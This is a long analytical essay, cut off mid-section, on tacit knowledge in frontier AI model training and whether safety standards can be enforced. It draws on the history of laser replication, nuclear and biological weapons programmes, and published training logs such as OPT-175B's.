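# Tacit Knowledge in Frontier Model Training and Enforceable Safety Standards

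## What is tacit knowledge, and what does a standard need in order to be enforced?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder has not fully put into words, formulas or code, and perhaps cannot. Explicit knowledge is recorded in a form that people can store, copy and send without its author, such as a manual, a blueprint or a computer program. Most skilled work uses both. For example, a baker may follow a printed recipe and still judge by touch when the dough is ready.

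The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because the frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, rely partly on experience and judgement. Governments, standards bodies and the labs themselves are writing safety standards for that work. If a model's safety depends on skill that nobody has put into words, a written standard may be unable to specify what the labs must do. How serious this problem is depends on what enforcement requires and on why the skill is unwritten, since some of the reasons are easy to remove.

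### Polanyi and the TEA laser

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with the example of riding a bicycle. Cyclists cannot say how they keep their balance, and may even believe a wrong theory of it. Yet they plainly know how to coordinate the muscles involved, because they do it every time they ride.

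Polanyi's explanation was that riders attend to the ride and only rely on the small muscular acts that make it up. If they turn their full attention to those acts, they can no longer perform well. Instructors can teach skills, but Polanyi argued that instructions work only so far as the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out, and that in this effort the pupil discovers something the teacher could not say. Medical students, for example, learn lists of symptoms from textbooks but cannot use them until they have practised at the bedside.

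Writing down a correct rule does not close this gap. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (Thornton, 2013) quotes Polanyi's rule for staying upright on a bicycle. A rider tilting by an angle α should steer towards the side of the tilt, along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. The physics is sound, but children don't learn to cycle from this rule.

Polanyi argued from everyday examples. The sociologist Harry Collins, then at the University of Bath, went into laboratories to study how scientists tried to pass on a skill. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed the spread of a new laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called Origin, announced it early in 1970 after keeping it classified for two years. The hard part was sending an even electrical discharge through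 gas at atmospheric pressure without it collapsing into an arc. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories, two government and five university, had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all seven. A considerable literature on the device soon appeared, and several people tried to build one from it. None of the scientists Collins interviewed had succeeded using written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports.

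Those who succeeded had been in contact with a laboratory that already had a working laser. They had visited or telephoned it, and in four of the twelve links Collins traced, someone had moved between laboratories for a long period. One visit was often not enough, and when the laser failed, more visits and calls followed. Two people tried to learn from an intermediary who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed. One British group made what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

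Collins gave one reason for such failures in a Physics Today *Q&A* (2021). The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor. Anyone working from a circuit diagram naturally stood it on the bench, which meant a long lead to the top electrode. That lead had too much inductance for the laser to fire. Anyone who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. In the early days, many of them copied the frame without knowing why it mattered.

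The experts could also overestimate the precision a laser needed. For one model, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one British laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

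This is a small study of a new device, and Collins conceded that he had picked a case unusually well suited to making his point. He did not claim that nobody could ever build the laser from written sources alone. By the time he published, one journal article had given scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to follow it, though its staff began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were right. But the same pattern has been found elsewhere, including in nuclear weapons design. Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) reports that Western physicists took some twenty years to repeat a set of Russian measurements on sapphire, and attributes at least part of the delay to know-how that had not been passed on.

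Thornton questions whether the laser's short lead counts as knowledge if nobody knew that its length mattered. On this view, the short lead was a feature of the apparatus that people preserved when they copied it. That seems right, and it makes the regulator's problem harder. A scientist who knows something but cannot express it can at least point to it, whereas no legal duty can make a laboratory report a cause of its success that nobody there has noticed.

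### Secret, unwritten and unwritable

Collins's later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps it from becoming explicit. Stephen Henry, a physician who reviewed the book for the journal of the Polanyi Society, supplied medical examples.

Relational tacit knowledge could be stated, but stays tacit because of how people happen to deal with one another, such as when nobody asks, notices or chooses to tell. For example, a doctor who is running late fails to see that a patient is annoyed, though the patient could have said so. Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of the limits of the human body and brain. People react too slowly to balance on a bicycle by following Polanyi's formula, though a robot might manage it. Collective tacit knowledge rests on social judgement that shifts with the setting. A written procedure for diagnosing a rash assumes that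 the patient thinks the rash is worth a visit, which varies between cultures, and that the doctor can already tell a rash from a burn and so chooses the right procedure.

Collins thinks people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but can never do so completely with collective knowledge. Stephen Turner disputes the collective category in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, arguing that it confuses a claim about what understanding logically requires with a factual claim about groups. He still accepts that tacit knowledge exists, and explains it through people's social capacities for understanding and interpretation.

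Technology also complicates Collins's line. Henry doubted in 2011 that anyone could build a machine to recognise a rash that kept changing its shape and place. Image-recognition software has since learned to classify skin conditions from labelled photographs, without anyone writing the rule down first. People can therefore transfer a skill to a machine without putting it into words. A lab might automate one of its own judgements this way and still be unable to tell an inspector what the judgement is.

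Economists have been more suspicious of the idea of tacit knowledge. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) offers a "skeptical economist's guide" to it. According to Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, their complaint is that scholars see a group working without a manual and conclude that its knowledge could not be written down. Cowan and colleagues divide knowledge into what people have articulated, what they could articulate but have not, and what nobody can articulate. They set the third category aside as "not very interesting" and concentrate on the second.

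Some of the knowledge in that middle only looks tacit. *To Know is to Be* (Bartholomaei, 2005) describes the "displaced codebook", in which a group once had a written source and now knows it so well that nobody opens it. An occasional visitor would think the group's knowledge had never been written down. In other cases it never has been, and the economists say that whether to codify it, that is, to turn it into explicit knowledge, "will depend on the perceived costs and benefits".

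Writing down tacit knowledge can be expensive. *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge* (Cowan and Foray, 1997) divides the work into building a model of the activity, creating a language for it and writing the messages. All three steps are expensive in a young field whose terms keep changing, and the written version needs constant upkeep. Kimble also stresses the commercial cost to a firm of writing down its scarcest skill, which makes that skill easier for a rival to copy.

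This explains a good deal of the laser story. The detailed article with the part numbers shows that somebody could write the details down once it seemed worth the trouble. But the calculation assumes that people know what there is to write down. Origin's scientists left the lead out of their papers because they did not know it was important, and no reward for documentation would have led them to include it until someone had worked out the role of inductance.

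Together, the two accounts give three reasons why an outsider may find nothing on paper. Some knowledge is secret. Its holders could state it, and may well have written it down, but they keep it back. Origin did this for two years, and the British scientist told visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Some knowledge is unwritten only because nobody has thought it worth the effort to write down. And some is unwritable, at least for now, because its holders cannot say what they are doing or because the right choice depends too much on circumstances for any list to cover.

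These kinds of knowledge need different remedies. A legal power to demand documents, with protection for trade secrets, lets a regulator obtain secret knowledge. A duty to keep records gets unwritten knowledge written down by changing the calculation that the economists describe, since the firm must now pay for the writing whether or not it sees a benefit. Neither remedy works for knowledge that cannot be written down. For some assurance about that, a regulator has to look at other things, such as results, training, or the presence of experienced people.

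Outsiders have trouble telling the three categories apart. Collins's visitors often could not tell whether their hosts were holding something back or did not know it themselves. A company that says its engineers "just use judgement" may be telling the truth, protecting a secret, or avoiding the cost of documentation. Insiders can also be wrong about their own knowledge, as the laboratory with the needlessly exact electrodes was. Knowledge can also move between categories. Nobody could write down the requirement for a short lead until somebody understood it. After that it was merely unwritten, and it now appears in a magazine interview.

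### How developers train a frontier model

An AI model of this kind is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are often hundreds of billions of numbers or more. The weights start out random, and training is the computation that sets them.

The developer first assembles text, computer code, images and other data from the web, books, licensed collections and, increasingly, other models. Staff write software to remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind of data to include. They also choose the design of the network and many settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

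A full-scale training run is too expensive to repeat for every idea, so researchers test ideas on small models. In an ablation, they change or remove one ingredient, train again, and compare the results. They then have to bet that whatever helped the small model will also help a model hundreds of times larger.

Pretraining comes next and is usually the longest single computation. The model reads vast amounts of text and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero when p is 1, about 0.69 when p is 0.5, and very large when p is close to 0. The training software averages the loss over many tokens, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that average, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this on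 thousands of chips for weeks or months.

During that time, chips fail and the loss sometimes jumps suddenly, which engineers call a loss spike. The software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model partway through training, so that staff can return to an earlier state and resume, perhaps with a different setting or without a suspect batch of data.

A pretrained model can continue text well but is not very useful until it goes through post-training. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that human raters or other models prefer, or that pass an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. They also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Before release, testers measure what it can do. Getting a model to show its full ability in a test, called elicitation, takes its own skill,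 because a poor prompt or a missing tool can make a capable model look weak.

Model training is in one respect far easier to record than building a laser. The training run is a computation, so the code, settings and logs can capture what the machines did in detail no physics laboratory could match. Because the work isn't manual, the somatic kind of tacit knowledge hardly arises. The files mostly leave out the reasoning behind the team's choices, such as why it trusted one ablation and ignored another, or why it decided a fluctuation in the loss didn't matter. A complete recipe, meaning the written data, settings and steps for one model, could be enough for an outsider to rebuild that model but not to develop the next one.

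### Types of standard, and four conditions for enforcement

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) separates the planning, acting and output stages of an organisation's work, and matches each with a type of rule that a regulator can use to make conduct safer.

An outcome standard, which Coglianese and Lazer call performance-based, sets a result that a firm must reach or avoid, such as a limit on emissions from a factory chimney, and leaves the method open. A process standard, which they call technology-based, prescribes how people do the work, for example by requiring the factory to fit a particular filter. Management-based regulation governs planning by requiring the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them, follow the plan and keep it under review.

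Coglianese and Lazer's main example is meat processing. American inspectors long relied on the sight and smell of carcasses, which do not reveal microbes. From 1996 the Department of Agriculture required processors to find the points in their production where contamination could be controlled, set a limit for each, monitor it, decide in advance what to do when a reading exceeded the limit, and keep records for inspectors. The processors chose the limits and the methods. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits industries in which firms differ a great deal and outputs are hard to monitor, and both descriptions fit frontier AI rather well.

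Whatever its type, a standard has to meet four conditions before anyone can enforce it:

1. The rule states what counts as compliance.
2. Someone outside the firm can observe whether the firm has complied.
3. An investigator can trace a breach to a particular person or organisation.
4. A penalty can follow.

A minimum cooking temperature for poultry easily meets all four conditions. The rule gives a number, an inspector can read the thermometer or the log, the plant has an address and a licence, and the agency can fine it or stop its shipments. If any one of these were missing, the rule would only be advice. The third and fourth conditions depend mostly on law and organisation, such as who holds a licence and what powers an agency has. Tacit practice causes the most difficulty for the first two, which are stating the requirement and checking compliance.

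Suppose a rule requires a developer, before releasing a model, to make a competent effort to find out whether the model could help someone produce a biological weapon. The developer's testers try various prompts, give the model tools, perhaps train it a little further on the task, and report a low score. An experienced tester has a sense of when a low score means that the model lacks the ability and when it means that the test was clumsy. The word "competent" refers to that sense, which the rule cannot spell out because the signs to look for change with each model. This makes the first condition hard to meet. The second is also hard to meet, because an outside inspector sees a score and a log of attempts, and an incapable model and an unskilled tester can produce the same score and much the same log.

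Collins met this difficulty when he moved from studying lasers to studying the early search for gravitational waves. Everyone could tell when a TEA laser worked, because its beam was strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke. Gravitational-wave detectors gave no such sign. Physicists disagreed about whether the waves were detectable, and therefore about whether a detector that found nothing was a good one. Repeating the experiment did not settle the matter, because they also disagreed about what counted as repeating it properly. A negative result on a test for a dangerous ability is much closer to the gravitational-wave case than to the laser, because there is no obvious sign of whether the model lacks the ability or the test missed it.

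The regulator could fall back on a process standard that lists the prompting methods, tools and hours of expert time every test must include. An inspector could check these from records, so the rule would meet both conditions. But a team without the tacit skill to run the test well could comply with every item and report a reassuring score, much as a physicist with a correct circuit diagram could build a laser that looked right but would not fire.

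## What did weapons programmes show about knowledge that is not on paper?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned the craft from the old one, anyone who wanted the bomb back would partly have to reinvent it. They were challenging the usual view that nobody can uninvent the bomb, because governments have spent enormous sums recording how to make it, spies have stolen some of the records, and the basic physics has been in textbooks for decades.

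"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that the skill of designing nuclear weapons lasts only as long as people practise it, even if the documents survive. A pause of about two generations might be enough to lose it. The paper draws its evidence from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, interviews with later designers, and other countries' attempts to build a bomb. If it is right, even a government that owned every document could not get the whole practice onto paper, and an AI regulator could hardly expect to do better.

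### A laboratory planned for a few dozen people

In May 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of Los Alamos, wrote that "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" could probably solve the theoretical problems. That autumn a colleague, John Manley, planned a laboratory for eighteen physicists, twenty assistants and five secretaries, and Oppenheimer added little to the plan. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, thought the rest would be easy once the factories had produced enough plutonium, and advised Edward Teller not to go to Los Alamos. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

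MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), attribute some of this growth to a decision to purify plutonium on the site, and much of the rest to practical work that the physicists had expected to be simple. The physicists had planned to buy one major component from the Army or Navy, but neither made anything suitable. They hired an entomologist and other biologists, who were used to handling tiny samples. In 1944 an unexpected property of plutonium forced them to abandon one of their designs, and colleagues had to talk Oppenheimer out of resigning. The replacement design depended on a branch of physics that few of them knew well, and much of their intuitive grasp of it came from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting British specialist.

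By the end, Los Alamos no longer resembled the large university physics department its founders had pictured. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that technological skill had proved as important as knowledge of nuclear physics.

That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the missing skill was tacit. Metallurgists and explosives engineers had textbooks too, and a physicist who lacks their knowledge may only need to read those books or hire a specialist. The property of plutonium that caused the 1944 crisis was a plain fact that nobody had yet measured. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that historians had not studied the episode with this question in mind, so their own reading is tentative. The staffing figures do show that some of the best physicists alive, who knew the theory, badly misjudged how much practical work it would take to turn it into a working device.

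### The designers' testimony

By the late 1980s far more of the knowledge was explicit. Designers simulated explosions with computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories about unclassified matters and asked what the software left out.

Weapons programmes showed that design depended a good deal on knowledge that was not on paper. One designer estimated that the computer programs explained at best 95 per cent of the physical phenomena, and sometimes only 50 per cent. Laboratories adjusted the programs to fit the results of explosive tests, and they thought a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25 per cent of it. For the rest, they relied on experienced designers' judgement about which parts of a program to trust and which changes to a weapon would matter.

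New designers learned this by working with older ones. Interviewees said that a newcomer with a good physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that there were about fifty good designers in the United States, and another about seventy. Younger designers brought their simulations to senior ones for review, and no design went into production without colleagues' approval. The review could be brutal. A designer at the Livermore laboratory in California told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a test, and described seeing men in tears over the reaction to theirs.

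One designer interviewed tried to write all of this down in a classified textbook but gave up, saying "It's too dynamic." The book was for colleagues with security clearance, so secrecy wasn't the obstacle, and the designer had already decided that the work was worth doing. The remark could mean that no words could convey the judgement, or that the field moved so fast that any chapter would soon be out of date. Economists who study codification describe the second problem as a cost of upkeep. If the field was moving too fast, a textbook could still have helped, provided someone paid for constant revision.

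The designers also had a motive to stress the role of judgement that people could learn only through testing, since it was a strong argument against the nuclear test ban that the United States was debating. MacKenzie and Spinardi saw this, but noted that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement. Neither did the computing specialists, who might have gained prestige by saying that their programs were enough. This supports the designers' account, though all of these people worked in the same few institutions and had absorbed the same professional culture.

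An earlier pause in testing provides evidence that depends less on anyone's motives. From 1958 the United States stopped its tests for about three years, and some senior staff left. One veteran recalled that people began to trust their calculations, and that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After the pause, an underground test revealed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. This could happen without any loss of documents, because the laboratories no longer had the people who would have doubted the calculations or the tests that would have corrected them.

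The testimony is also limited because the interviewees had spent their careers on compact, highly optimised weapons, where small errors can ruin the result. They called simpler designs more forgiving. Their experience, though a good guide to the most advanced designs, is therefore a poor guide to how much judgement a first, crude weapon requires.

### Copying with the drawings in hand

The Soviet Union came close to testing whether stolen documents could save a country most of the work of building a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet weapon design, decided in 1945 that copying it was safer than relying on his own team's design.

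Khariton asked for seventy people, and officials wanted to know why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number. The first Soviet test came in 1949, four years after his team received the stolen information, which was slightly longer than the original American project had taken. Khariton later said the information had not greatly reduced the amount of experimental work.

More than twenty members of the British mission had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, so they compiled a manual from memory. Fuchs was especially helpful because his spying had left him with outstanding recall of the details. The first British plan for a postwar atomic research centre assumed fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme employed over 5,000 people outside its industrial workforce, more than 1,000 of them on the weapon. The team had meant to make an exact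 copy of the American bomb but changed the design twice.

| Programme | Began | First test | Had people from an earlier programme | Tried to copy a design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No |

These dates, from MacKenzie and Spinardi's own chronology, support their argument less strongly than they suggest. The Soviet copyists were no faster than the original programme, which fits the idea that documents are not enough. But Britain, with experienced people and a manual, took as long as France, which had neither. If tacit knowledge were the main constraint, Britain should have been faster. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the British mission had not worked on every part of the job, that Britain had fewer resources,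 and that other parts of the British state would not release skilled staff. These explanations are plausible, but they make a programme's length weak evidence about any one factor. Each country also had to build an industry to make plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this and decline to give an estimate in months or years.

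The Livermore case avoids that difficulty, because the laboratory could draw on the American stock of material. The government set it up in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. Its cleared staff could read the Los Alamos documents, but few had designed a weapon before, and the two laboratories were on poor terms. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and the first left the tower that held the device standing. The laboratory had no success until March 1955.

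*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, treats the Livermore tests as an excellent example of competent people who had every document but no experience. But Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and its staff were trying out novel materials, so the tests are weak evidence of whether someone who followed the documents would have succeeded.

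The overseas record is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the theory. When MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, every country's first test seemed to have worked, and they acknowledged that this was evidence against a strong version of their view. The main exception since then is North Korea, whose 2006 explosion was so small that most analysts judged it a partial failure. Teams that had never built a bomb were able to acquire the skill they lacked by experimenting on components before the full test.

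Dennis's summary fits this evidence better than the language of uninvention. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme, but will probably cause more early failures and make the programme slower and more expensive. Pakistan, which according to American officials received a tested design from China, still needed several years to make it work. Iraq bought a great deal of equipment and collected the relevant literature, but after some fifteen years it had no weapon in 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi point to its shortage of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed its most direct route to plutonium.

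Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful weapons programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They sent their own young scientists abroad, often to civilian nuclear laboratories, and then brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. Even with this training, programmes had to learn much by trial and error. Iranian engineers had plenty of written information about enrichment machines, but lost a large number of them before tracing the fault to a small lapse in assembly. Carrigan also found that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists never left en masse to sell their skills, which many Western officials had feared in the 1990s. He complains that Western governments watched for experts leaving Russia and paid little attention to students arriving, among them hundreds of Iranians.

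### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 Livermore took the opposite approach and tested how far a newcomer could get with public documents alone. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2025) describe the Nth Country Experiment, which the laboratory named after the unknown next country to get the bomb. Two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, were asked to design a credible weapon from unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The managers understood that knowledge can pass without being written down, so they let the physicists communicate with their supervisors only in writing, for fear that a raised eyebrow would give something away.

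The work took about three person-years over three years. After the last of many briefings, a weapons designer told Dobson and Selden that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that a new nuclear state was limited by access to plutonium or uranium, not by scientific know-how.

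This is strong evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi on design. The interviewees said a newcomer takes five years to begin doing useful design work, and three outsiders did such work without apprenticeship, though at a much cruder level. But nobody built the device. The experimenters assumed they had the factories and the several hundred staff needed to make it, and the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble with production.

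The experimenters also had help from anonymous weapons designers. When they wanted an experiment, they described it in writing, and the designers worked out the result and sent it back. Khariton's team had to do the work to get such answers. James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the final report, placed the three experimenters in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and when asked whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested not. He also dismissed the popular idea that the secret of the bomb could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper, since most technical people would think transferring the understanding much harder.

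Like anyone who follows a pioneer, Dobson and Selden had two advantages over the wartime scientists. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of published work in neighbouring fields. MacKenzie and Spinardi see the first as a major reason not to overstate their own case. People who know that a task is feasible have more reason to try again after an early failure, and governments that know it have more reason to fund the work.

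### Whether the knowledge vanishes

MacKenzie and Spinardi focus on a few dozen designers whose judgement could be lost when they die. Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, objected in 2007 that weapons knowledge was always spread over many specialisms, and that it changes over time rather than vanishing.

Much of MacKenzie and Spinardi's own evidence supports this. Machinists and production workers had skills that the designers did not. For one manufacturing step, engineers tried several instruments and found none that matched the human eye. When a part picked up a nick or scratch, the factory asked the laboratory whether it mattered, and Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon. Neither side could have kept production going alone. Since American laboratories stopped explosive testing in 1992, they have certified old warheads by other means.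 As a result, their experience of full tests has shrunk, while their skill in simulation and in diagnosing old components has grown.

Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that to uninvent the bomb, or give it up for good, a country would have to take apart a system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs, of which tacit knowledge is one part. Even then, he thinks a state determined to rebuild regardless of time and cost could probably do so.

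Spreading knowledge among many people protects the whole, but a single piece can still disappear without anyone noticing. This happened in the United States with Fogbank, the code name for a classified material used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine missiles. Factories made it in the 1980s and then stopped. In 2000 the government decided to make more to refurbish the warheads. Government auditors, quoted by Fox News, said the responsible agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, "had kept few records of the process" and almost all the expert staff had retired or left. Staff reconstructed the process from historical records, according to a 2009 Los Alamos journal article quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

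According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, the engineers attempting the reconstruction arrived at a tentative process in March 2007, but the material had problems in final testing. Another attempt that September also failed, and a workable method took a further year. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, put the cost of the production problems at $69 million and the delay at a year or more.

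Staff eventually traced the problem to an impurity. According to the fullest account, on the popular history site Historic Mysteries, the new production line's modern cleaning processes removed an impurity that the original, dirtier process had left in and that the material needed. *Curating the Stockpile*, a post by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group critical of the laboratories, confirms that the impurity was the key and links to the Los Alamos article. The people who first made Fogbank evidently did not know that it needed the impurity, just as nobody had recognised that the laser's short lead was a cause of its success.

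People disagree about what the Fogbank episode proves about lost expertise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, argues that the auditors found bad management. The auditors did report that the agency knew it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities. It had planned to build a new plant early and practise in an old pilot plant, but it opened the new plant about a year late and did not use the pilot plant as intended. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since supporters of designing new warheads had used the loss of Fogbank as an argument for them. The two explanations are compatible, because the agency had lost the knowledge and better managers would have found that out sooner and at lower cost. The agency says today's Fogbank is at least as good as the original, and the Center repeats this.

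Some of this loss was avoidable. Staff at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made plutonium components until it closed, documented every process in detail, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says that its own staff still use those records. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Government watchdog finds 3 issues disrupting US nuclear modernization efforts* describes a later audit, which found that the recipes for other weapons materials were also poorly documented or that workers had seldom practised them.

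A full record of Fogbank's ingredients and their sources might have let later chemists compare the old batches with the new, even though no instruction could have mentioned an impurity that nobody knew was useful. A duty to record everything, including what seems irrelevant, can therefore preserve evidence of a cause that no expert could have stated.

### Biological weapons

Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), extended the argument to biology, where ingredients are cheaper and much of the science is in open journals. Both drew on interviews with former weapons scientists and concluded that analysts paid too much attention to published methods and purchasable equipment, and too little to hands-on skill and the organisations that sustained it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that secrecy harms the programmes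 that rely on it, because it keeps specialists from learning from one another. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but it tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s.

Critics answer that such barriers fall over time. Dennis gives the civilian example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. When it was new, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine. AI may also lower the barrier by answering practical questions that a novice would once have asked a colleague. In the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, one leading model outscored 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took part.

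Good answers from an AI model do not necessarily give a novice practical laboratory skill. In a randomised trial that the research group Active Site reported in early 2026, 153 novices attempted basic laboratory work. Those with AI models from mid-2025 completed the core sequence of tasks no more often than those with only the internet, though they did somewhat better on several individual steps. For models of that time, the trial supports Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Models have improved a great deal since, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

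### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

A company trying to train a frontier model from published papers is in roughly the same position as the French or Chinese programme. It knows that it can be done and can read widely, but it has to rebuild the practical skill through its own failures. The weapons record suggests that a determined, well-funded newcomer will succeed, though late and over budget. A lab's unwritten know-how therefore gives it a lead of uncertain length, and governments would be unwise to count on that know-how as a safeguard against other developers.

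Engineers who say that only experienced people can judge whether a model is safe are probably in a similar position to the weapons designers, since they too benefit if regulators believe them. MacKenzie and Spinardi checked the designers' testimony by asking people in the same organisation who would gain from saying the opposite, and that method is worth borrowing.

Test explosions corrected overconfident nuclear designers by showing whether a weapon released about the energy they expected. People who judge the safety of AI mostly lack this kind of correction. Engineers training a model get it from the loss, but evaluators testing for dangerous abilities do not, and neither did the physicists searching for gravitational waves. The evaluators are therefore more like the weapons laboratories during the pause in nuclear testing.

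Unlike the makers of Fogbank, a lab that keeps the complete files of a training run also keeps any ingredient whose importance nobody has noticed, so someone can search for it later. A lab does not have this protection if it deletes its old data or loses track of which version it used.

The comparison fails for theft. Fuchs's documents gave the Soviet Union a description of the bomb, and building one from it took four years and a new industry. A model's weights are the finished product, stored as a file, so a thief who copies them has exactly the developer's model without needing any of the skill that went into training it. Running the model takes suitable chips and software, but many people already run models whose developers publish the weights, and few of them could have trained one. The thief would still not know how to train the next model, but the stolen one would come without the delay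 that tacit knowledge imposed on every nuclear programme.

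## Which decisions in a training run are made by judgement?

Developers usually publish the recipe that worked and leave out the false starts and repairs behind it. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts and builds open models, attributes this partly to "rosy retrospection", since every choice seems obvious once it has worked. A few teams have published what happened during a run, including decisions they regretted. Three of the fullest records cover Meta's OPT-175B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, and Marin 32B, from a project that began at Stanford University. In these names, "175B" and "32B" are the models' sizes in billions of weights.

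These records show how each decision was made. A rule written beforehand could have settled some of them, and a standard could have imposed that rule. For others, the team understood the reason only afterwards, so a standard could at most have required a record. In other cases, the team relied on someone who had met the problem before.

### OPT-175B: changing the settings by hand

Meta trained OPT-175B between November 2021 and January 2022 to roughly match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Meta announced in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it was releasing the full day-to-day logbook. According to notes by Glenn Lockwood, the logbook is 114 pages long. He calculates from the dates that the job was running for only 52 to 59 per cent of the time.

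*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that machine failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and that the team replaced more than 100 machines. For each manual restart, the engineers paused training, ran diagnostic tests, removed the faulty machines and resumed from the last checkpoint. Engineers could write this procedure down in advance. Software handled the simpler cases, with an estimated 70 or more automatic restarts.

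Decisions were harder when the loss diverged, meaning that it climbed and did not come back down. The engineers could usually recover by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint, but they had to choose which checkpoint. They noticed that when the loss diverged, the last layer's outputs tended to grow suddenly and the loss scale, a multiplier that stops the chips from rounding very small numbers to zero, tended to collapse. So they picked restart points where the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the last layer's outputs shrank.

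The team found other remedies by trial and error. The gradient is the calculated effect of each weight on the loss, and an optimizer uses it to update the weights. Early in the run, the team lowered its cap on the size of the gradient from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. It also tried a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and the team switched back. Resetting the loss scale helped the run recover from some divergences but not others.

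Zhang and colleagues published the learning rate they used, including every change they made during the run. The schedule is fully explicit but would be a poor one for another team to copy, because the engineers lowered the rate in response to trouble that might never occur in another run. Another team could use the skill of recognising trouble, part of which the paper records in its test for choosing a restart point.

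### SmolLM3: faults that small tests missed

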